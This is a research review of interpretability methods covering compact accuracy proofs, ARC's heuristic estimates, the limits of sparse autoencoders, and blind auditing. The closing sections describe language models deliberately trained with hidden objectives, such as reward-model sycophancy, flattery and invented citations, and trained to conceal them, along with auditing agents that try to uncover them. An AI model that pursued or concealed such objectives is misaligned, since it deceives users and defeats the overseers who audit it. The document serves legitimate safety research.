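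*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a statistical method for evaluating causal claims. The method tests a proposed explanation together with its translations, which guards against a team reporting the algorithm but omitting the elaborate translation that made it fit. But the method usually compares outputs or scores, so two different mechanisms with the same effects could still pass.

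Researchers can also use a common score as a training target. *MechRL* (2026) trained an AI agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing connections, and rewarded it for faithfulness. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent also found a faithful circuit for a new one, which could save researchers a lot of work. But Wang's simpler circuit had scored well on faithfulness without the backup heads, so an agent with this reward probably gains little by including them. Researchers who use such an agent should test its circuits separately for completeness.

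*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses tools for verifying neural networks to find circuits and prove that they match the network over a continuous range of inputs, and over a range of values for the parts outside the circuit. The method can also prove that a circuit is minimal under several definitions. Ordinary tests check only the inputs and replacement values that researchers sample.

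Such a proof would have helped Wang and colleagues, who could test only a tiny fraction of the 67 million sets of heads. But people still have to choose the ranges and how to measure a match. Also, a proof that one circuit matches the network does not rule out others that match equally well. Compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy, avoid some of this difficulty because they do not require the explanation to be unique.

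## Proofs of performance for small neural networks

A compact proof guarantees that a trained network reaches at least a stated accuracy, using an explanation of how the network works to avoid checking every input. It is interpretability's closest counterpart to program verification, with the network in place of the program and the task in place of the specification. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and tried it on networks with about 8,000 parameters.

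### From an explanation to a guarantee

The researchers write a program C that reads a network's parameters and computes a number. They then prove, once, that for every network M of the same design

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

Running C on a particular trained network gives a number b, and the network's accuracy must be at least b. The full proof consists of the general argument and a record of the run. The record is usually far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

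A program C that always outputs 0 satisfies the inequality but is useless. One that runs the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for most networks. An explanation helps because it lets C deal with many inputs at once.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. C uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation only lowers b. Sutter and colleagues found that an untrained network could pass under causal abstraction. Here an untrained network can't get a high b, because its accuracy is low and b can never exceed the accuracy.

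### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had a single attention head. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and the networks got 99.92% right on average.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. With the input 12, 40, 39, 7, the number 40 gets about 77% of the attention and 39 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs contain no number larger than 6.

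One proof uses this structure to consider at most three different values at a time. For the example above, it checks sequences made from the largest number (40), the last number (7) and one of the others, such as 12, 40, 12, 7. Because the head averages what it copies, a mixture of the other numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. If the network gets all the simpler sequences right, it must therefore get the original right too. The proof has to check at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three values. It somewhat underestimates the network's accuracy because it counts an input as wrong if the network might fail on any of its simpler sequences.

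Shorter proofs consider two values at a time and assume the worst about the third, which can be much too pessimistic. Suppose the network's lead for the right answer is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y. When y is 1 the terms are 10 and 0, and when y is 2 they are 0 and 10, so the lead is always 10. A program that finds the worst case of each term separately gets 0 + 0, because it has used a different y in each. Moving the part of the second term that depends on y into the first gives the correct minimum of 10. A correction of this kind doubled the guarantee of one short proof:

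| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three values at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two values at a time, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two values at a time, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

The three-value proof is therefore about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It also works for longer inputs. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, while the three-value proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

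A random sample of inputs gives a good estimate of average accuracy with little compute, so a proof isn't needed for that alone. Gross and colleagues used sampling to estimate the accuracy of the 20-number networks at 99.5%. A proof adds certainty and a way to grade explanations. Among short proofs of the same type, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, though even in the clearest case this accounted for only about 41% of the variation.

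### Two accounts of the same networks

Wu, Jaburi and others, including Gross, used compact proofs to compare the contradictory explanations that Lan and colleagues cite as a warning to auditors. The explanations are of networks that learn to combine the operations of a group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are 120² = 14,400 possible pairs.

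In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and outputs the answer whose matrix matches the product. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network instead sorts rearrangements into classes, such as the 24 that move object 2 to position 4. On their account, each neuron detects when the combined rearrangement is outside a particular class and then favours the answers outside that class.

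Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The structure is easiest to picture with four objects at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Every rearrangement of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which a matrix can describe, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. But each neuron depends only on where one corner goes under each input. Of the 24 rearrangements, 6 send a given corner to a given place, so the neuron treats those 6 alike. Stander and colleagues had seen this pattern. Networks trained on five objects use five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, with at least one neuron for each pair of points.

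To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. Because the idealised network is symmetrical, its lead for the right answer is the same on every input and can be found with a single run. The program then calculates how much the real network's lead could differ from the ideal one. If the ideal lead is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must also be right.

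Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-object task. Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network and confirmed an average accuracy of 100%. The new program took 0.75 seconds but guaranteed an average accuracy of only 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for the rest. They inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation in one of two specific ways. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

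A program based on Stander and colleagues' classes could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it did not explain how the network multiplies the matrices.

These bounds alone could not have settled the dispute. A guarantee of 0% may only mean that somebody wrote a poor program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic about the classes. They write that turning an informal explanation into a rigorous bound "is itself informal, by necessity". They also wrote the programs for both their own explanation and a rival one, and they had less reason to work hard on the rival's.

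The new idea did more to resolve the contradiction. Wu and colleagues proved that their description of how a single neuron responds to one input is equivalent to the two earlier observations combined. Their account also describes how the neurons work together, and it solved a puzzle in the 2023 results. Two representations of the five-object group use matrices of the same size, but networks learned one much more often than the other. On the new account, the common one needs 5 points and 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 points and 100 neurons. As with the rival topologists, a third team ended the disagreement, but this time it could also explain why both earlier teams had seemed right.

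The formal criterion therefore mostly confirmed a better idea. It was more useful for finding the limits of that idea, since Wu and colleagues realized they did not understand some of their networks when they tried to prove bounds for them and failed. Intervention tests had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by intervening on networks, but when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not work as the account described, the results still seemed to support it.

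### Judging explanations by several virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with the same dispute and ask how researchers should choose between two explanations that both look valid. They draw on four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, and define most of them mathematically.

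One virtue is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation accounts for observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each separately. For two observations x₁ and x₂ and an explanation E, it is

log [P(x₁ and x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))].

Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs, and are always active together. Under an explanation in which they are independent, the probability that both are active is 1/4, and the co-explanation is zero. Under an explanation in which one signal drives both, the probability is 1/2. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 is 2, so the co-explanation is log₂ 2, or one bit.

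An explanation should also be hard to vary. To check this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi subtract the explanation's complexity from the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, and ask whether any small edit would raise the result. An exception added to rescue a failing explanation may improve the fit, but it also adds complexity. They consider being hard to vary especially important for choosing between explanations, along with simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning success on data not used to form the explanation.

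They judge compact proofs promising because the method takes many virtues into account. Requiring a short proof favors simple explanations, for instance, and requiring a tight bound favors accurate ones. Jaburi helped develop the proofs for group operations, so this is partly an insider's judgment. Still, the framework explains why the account by Wu and colleagues was convincing even without its bounds. The account unified two sets of observations and explained a third that it was not designed for.

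The virtues are harder to use as a formal validation criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three measures of simplicity and acknowledge that they may rank explanations differently. One of them, the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation, is impossible to compute in general. Two auditors could agree on every definition and still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation, though the framework would at least make it clear what they disagreed about.

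### What a bound on accuracy leaves open

A guarantee of 95.3% leaves almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million four-number inputs uncovered. Training a network to misbehave on one secret input would hardly change its accuracy or the bound. The proofs by Gross and colleagues handle inputs in groups, so they can also bound accuracy when some inputs are more common than others. But each answer is still either right or wrong by a rule that everyone accepts.

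In principle the method works for any behaviour that researchers can score formally, but nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's answer is honest or its advice is safe. If researchers used another AI model to score the answers, they could at best prove that the chatbot's answers score well under that model, and the specification gap would remain.

Another limitation is that the general argument concerns exact numbers, while computers use rounded ones. Gross and colleagues left this problem to later work, though they expected existing methods to be able to handle it.

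### Errors that grow with the network

Larger networks are a more serious obstacle. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten one proof by approximating each of several matrices separately. The individual errors were small, but the proof had to allow for the worst way they could combine. This made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof's bound on performance became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

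The same problem arises from one layer to the next. If a layer can multiply an incoming error by at most K and adds an error of its own, then

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error.

With K = 2 and a new error of 1 at each layer, the limit is 1 after the first layer, 3 after the second and 1,023 after the tenth.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to build compact proofs for a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. People had previously written a new proof by hand for each network and task. The researchers instead derived one from a crosscoder, a tool that splits the activity of several layers into a shared set of features. Their proof treats each neuron as if one feature controlled it and counts the influence of all other features as error. On average, the largest feature supplied only 30% of the total influence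 on a neuron. The researchers raised this to 80% by changing how they trained the crosscoder, but the change made its reconstruction of the model's activity about 20% worse. They obtained meaningful bounds within single layers, but none for the whole model.

Researchers have reached larger models by proving much narrower claims. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers that represent a sentence change slightly. They tested two heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified as detectors of repeated names. Under very small changes, the method certified one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one sentence. Wang and colleagues had put both heads in the same class, so this difference adds to their account. But the largest changes in the main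 tests were about 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified range around each sentence contains no other sentence.

The largest model Zhang and colleagues tried was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. They certified 41.1% of cases, while a search found no counterexamples in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. For layers beyond the first, the certificates rely on an error estimate from sampling, with a safety margin, so they are weaker than ordinary proofs. By late 2026, certificates of this narrow kind existed for models with hundreds of millions of parameters, but useful guarantees of a whole network's accuracy apparently still existed only for toy networks.

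### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, does not expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict because it must rule out every unlucky interaction between a network's parts. Similarly, mathematicians expect a tenth of π's digits to be zeros, since nobody has found a pattern that would make zeros more or less common, but they cannot prove it.

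ARC therefore works on heuristic explanations, in which researchers assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. They must revise the resulting best estimate if they find more structure. For the networks that find the largest number, a heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did, but it does not guarantee that the true accuracy is at least that high.

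ARC grades these explanations by adding the number of coincidences an explanation has to point out to the surprise that remains in the behaviour afterwards, both measured in bits. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the 256 possible inputs give 256 bits of surprise. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit but reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, so the output is "P or not P", which is always true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

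By 2025 ARC had turned to the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling can. This would matter most for rare disasters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials to detect it. Someone who knew that the events were independent could estimate each probability from about a million trials and multiply the results.

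ARC does not expect people to read these explanations, which it thinks could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand. An algorithm would turn each explanation into an estimate, and labs and regulators would have to trust the algorithm as programmers trust compilers. ARC requires its estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning that they follow from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It has no formal definition of the term.

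*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also objects that an explanation of limited length must cover a model's hidden scheming, which contributes nothing to the performance being explained, without wasting space on other irrelevant details. The same problem affects compact proofs, since the shortest proof of good accuracy need not mention a rare dangerous behaviour.

ARC has made progress mainly on simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that is more efficient than sampling for a basic type of network, but the networks are untrained and have random parameters. Training adds the structure that an explanation would have to capture. In June 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote that the group did not fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it in an estimate. He also described a plan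 to record structure as it forms during training, because it might be too hard to find in a finished network.

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* offered other researchers a set of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, to explain. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Gross and colleagues could prove useful bounds for networks hundreds of times larger because they only had to understand each network well enough to shorten the calculation, and their compact proofs could check the rest by brute force.

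## Sparse autoencoders and the judgement of researchers

Compact proofs have given useful guarantees only for tiny networks. For large language models, many interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features, few of them active at once. They became one of the field's most popular methods after 2023. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would work less on them, even though researchers had never agreed on a test that a sparse autoencoder had to pass.

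### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a small language model that Anthropic studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those combinations. It is a small network that reads the activations x from one place in a larger network. For each of its features it calculates a strength fᵢ, which is never below zero, and it then rebuilds the activations as

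x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, an autoencoder with more features than neurons could reconstruct the activations perfectly from combinations that people can't interpret.

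Neither term measures whether a feature has a meaning, or whether the larger network uses it. Researchers have to check both afterwards.

### Why the first results persuaded people

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) describes what Anthropic's researchers found in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with sets of features, called dictionaries, that ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 features, and closely studied a dictionary of 4,096.

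One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text on which the feature was active and 98% of the text on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers gave the model a list of numbers to continue and held the feature at its maximum, the model produced Arabic script. They also found a very similar feature in a second model trained from a different random start.

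This is good evidence about one feature, but Bricken and colleagues admitted that they had cherry-picked the features they tested this way. They chose Arabic script because a computer can easily recognise it. They had also looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They relied partly on inspecting features and judging whether these seemed interpretable. A separate group got similar results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which made it less likely that the findings were peculiar to Anthropic's model.

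*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words). On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures. Others responded to lying or to flaws in computer code, though Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding too much from the existence of such features.

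Anthropic called the work the "first ever detailed look inside" a modern commercial language model. It also released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. The model kept returning to the bridge in its answers, so people who knew nothing about autoencoders could see the effect. The demonstration showed that the feature influences what the model writes, but not that it is one of the model's basic concepts, or that a simpler method would have failed to find it.

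An early forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praised the work but objected to naming features after the examples that activated them most strongly. Most of the text that activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature had nothing to do with the bridge. Similarly, only 25% of the text that weakly activated the Arabic feature was in Arabic script.

### Two research communities

Anthropic's standing helped the method spread. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe that the company's work often sets the direction for other interpretability researchers, and they list eleven follow-ups to the 2023 result.

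They describe two communities that studied language models with similar methods but rarely read each other's work. The older one grew out of research on natural language processing and had its own academic workshop from 2018. The newer one called its work "mechanistic interpretability", a term coined in 2020 by Chris Olah, a co-author of both Anthropic papers. Many of its members came from outside the field because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in online chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case it sped up dangerous AI. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave the newer community millions of dollars in grants.

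Researchers in the older community complained that newcomers kept rediscovering known results. Saphra and Wiegreffe have published in that community, so they have a reason to stress who was first, but they cite specific precedents. By 2018, for instance, researchers had found that many methods for reading information out of a network seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Anyone who knew that work would have had a reason to test sparse autoencoders on random networks early.

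Interpretability researchers have made their tools easy to use. The website Neuronpedia displays the texts that activate each feature, and Google DeepMind released a large set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. But Anthropic kept the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret and left units off some of its graphs, so outsiders could not repeat its sparse autoencoder experiment on that model. They could still test general claims about the method on open models, and most of the criticism came from these tests.

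### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a network's true features. Such a set of features should be complete, and none of them should break down into simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing autoencoders of different sizes.

Leask and colleagues first compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the same layer of GPT-2 small. In the larger dictionary, 657 features had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than usual, and the larger one's was 0.29 higher. Copying unmatched features into the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

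A larger dictionary is the obvious remedy, but the sparsity penalty then favours features that combine several of the network's own. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, and "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles, each of length 1. An autoencoder can reconstruct the activations for a blue square with both features at strength 1, for a total of 2, or with a single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between them, at strength √2 (about 1.41). The single feature gives an equally good reconstruction with a smaller penalty. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may therefore contain nine combinations instead of the six features the network uses.

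Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

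The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features may contain something that the parts miss. Leask and colleagues also studied just two language models, with dictionaries far smaller than Anthropic's. But they showed that a larger dictionary can be more complete while its features are less basic, and they advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

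### Scores that a random network can match

Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, so researchers automated the judgement of whether a feature is interpretable. A language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The feature's score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations.

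Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind explain how an autoencoder could get a high average interpretability score without being useful. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons and a dictionary has 10,000 features, 9,500 of which are easy to describe because each responds to one particular pair of words. The other 500 could reconstruct the activations by themselves and be impossible to interpret, yet they would hardly affect the average. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

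*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a more troubling result in its title. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so an autoencoder may find features that describe the text. Bricken and colleagues foresaw this possibility, so they also checked how the Arabic feature affected the model's output. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against features supported only by a good description than against those that have passed an intervention test.

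Reconstruction is an unreliable guide too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to split up than the artificial data, but Anthropic's figure of 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet can't by itself show that the autoencoder had found the right features.

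### Simple probes do better

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary ones under conditions that should have favoured the features, such as scarce data, wrong labels and test examples unlike the training examples. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing once they found a stronger method to compare against.

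Smith and colleagues tried to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 was harmful. They made the task harder by including jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 unfamiliar ones, including some jailbreaks held out of training. They predicted that a probe using only a few meaningful features would do better on the unfamiliar examples because it would have fewer chances to fit accidental patterns.

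The opposite happened. On the unfamiliar examples, the ordinary probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

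Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. This barely changed the score on familiar test examples, but lowered it by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had apparently discarded some information that the probe needed.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing faults in the dataset. In an early version of the experiment, a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests very well, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting such faults made the comparison fairer and probably improved the ordinary probe. Kantamneni and Engels had used simpler methods to find similar faults.

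### The defenders' replies

The strongest defence came from Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, with every concept separated, might not produce better probes. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, and Marks had seen little reason to expect that. He thought a fairer test would let a person use their understanding of the features, for example by removing those related to gender from a classifier that should ignore gender. Marks and his colleagues had done this successfully, but he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

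Another commenter pointed out that the autoencoder starts at a disadvantage, because its features contain less information than the original activations. The model's concept of harm may also differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. An autoencoder that found the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the labels, even though interpretability researchers want to find the model's concept. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead of the labels, such as whether it will refuse.

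These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a test of whether the features are real, but they are a weaker defence of the method's usefulness. Before the experiment, Smith and colleagues predicted that the restriction to a few features would help, and they chose a task that matters for safety. If autoencoders fail to isolate harmful intent, people who want to monitor for it need another tool, whatever the reason for the failure.

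### Usefulness as the standard

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks and proposed judging interpretability methods by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that stand in for a larger goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, often trying to reduce the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, its members had not known what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be.

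They also recommended trying the simplest method first. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from acting on its awareness of being tested, the best method they found was to subtract a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

A proxy task can mislead researchers much as a bad specification can. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss any model that deceives people more carefully.

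One critic commented on the essay that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small practical steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, predicts that researchers who pursue both understanding and task scores will end up pursuing only the scores. This worry is reasonable, but researchers can also turn understanding into a task. For instance, an explanation may imply that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving, which anyone can then test.

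Researchers were still studying sparse autoencoders in late 2026. In October, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposed a new way to detect features that still mix several concepts or duplicate one another. Barez and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders at length in their November survey, including faults such as features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. The survey treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current approaches.

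The main successors to sparse autoencoders are crosscoders and transcoders. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer does, not only what it contains. According to *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), transcoder features are also easier to interpret. Smith and colleagues doubted that either successor would transform the field soon, since both have many of the same problems as sparse autoencoders. Other new tools describe activations in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read, but the model that writes them may make up their content.

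### What changed people's minds

The tests did most to change beliefs about what sparse autoencoders find. In the forum discussion of March 2025, even Marks was content to call the method a kind of "fancy clustering" with some connection to the network's mechanisms. He said he had never expected more, but agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds substantially.

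The tests did not settle how much effort the method deserved. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said he had based his judgement on the combination of several failed applications, a growing list of technical faults and the shortage of convincing successes. Nobody had said in advance how many failures would be enough. Marks accepted much of the same evidence but thought some of it counted against interpretability in general. At about the same time, Anthropic published new work based on transcoders.

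The critics also had ties to the group that changed course. Nanda co-authored the study by Leask and colleagues. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists Joshua Engels, who helped lead the probing study at MIT, as a co-author of the DeepMind essay. These researchers had invested in the method and, as the probing team put it, "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative results more believable. But counting the studies and the change of strategy as separate verdicts overstates how many people reached them independently.

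Google DeepMind's decision probably changed what other researchers worked on more than any single experiment did. Google DeepMind is a large laboratory that had supplied many of the field's tools, and LessWrong's moderators promoted the announcement partly because it explained a change of direction as well as reporting results. By Wiblin's account, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of them were therefore new and had to decide quickly which methods to learn.

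Researchers' judgement of a method can influence how many people work on it, which can make later evidence about the method harder to interpret, as it did for program verification after 1979. If sparse autoencoders improve slowly from now on, the reason may be that the method is limited or that fewer people are trying to improve it.

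## Blind audits and the use of interpretability in release decisions

A blind audit tests investigators on a problem whose answer somebody already knows. A red team trains a language model to have a flaw and keeps the flaw secret, then a blue team examines the model and reports what it finds. Researchers can usually agree on whether the blue team found the flaw, even though they never agreed on what a good sparse autoencoder should achieve. Amazon had similar evidence for its model checker, which found a bug that the engineers already knew about.

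### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential blind audit in 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. A red team trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates a model's answers during training, even when this did not help the user. The red team also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four blue teams that investigated found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

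The teams had several kinds of tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the success to teams that inspected the active features of a sparse autoencoder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more cautious in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing that several teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. Neither account shows how those teams would have done without the tools. Four teams are too few for that comparison, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the audit blind.

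### Repeating the audit with AI investigators

AI agents can play the same game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The agent often fixated on an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They had developed the agent on the same game, so both figures may be too high.

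The repeated runs also let the researchers compare tools. They found that interpretability and a search engine that finds training documents by their meaning were key to winning. An interpretability tool only has to suggest where to look if the agent then checks the hypothesis. In one example, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

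Searching the training data helps an auditor a lot when the flaw came from that data, but an outside auditor may not have access to it. The best evidence that an interpretability tool can make up for this lack of access comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first turns a set of activations into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. In the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

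Agents given this tool to investigate the model from Marks's audit found the root cause of its behaviour more often than agents without the tool, and some succeeded without seeing the training data. However, the test covered only one model and was run by the people who built the tool.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether such results hold for other flaws. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

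An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With each of the three best tools, it succeeded in between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs, and all three had a second AI model write many varied prompts.

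White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal values, did less well. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with conversation alone.

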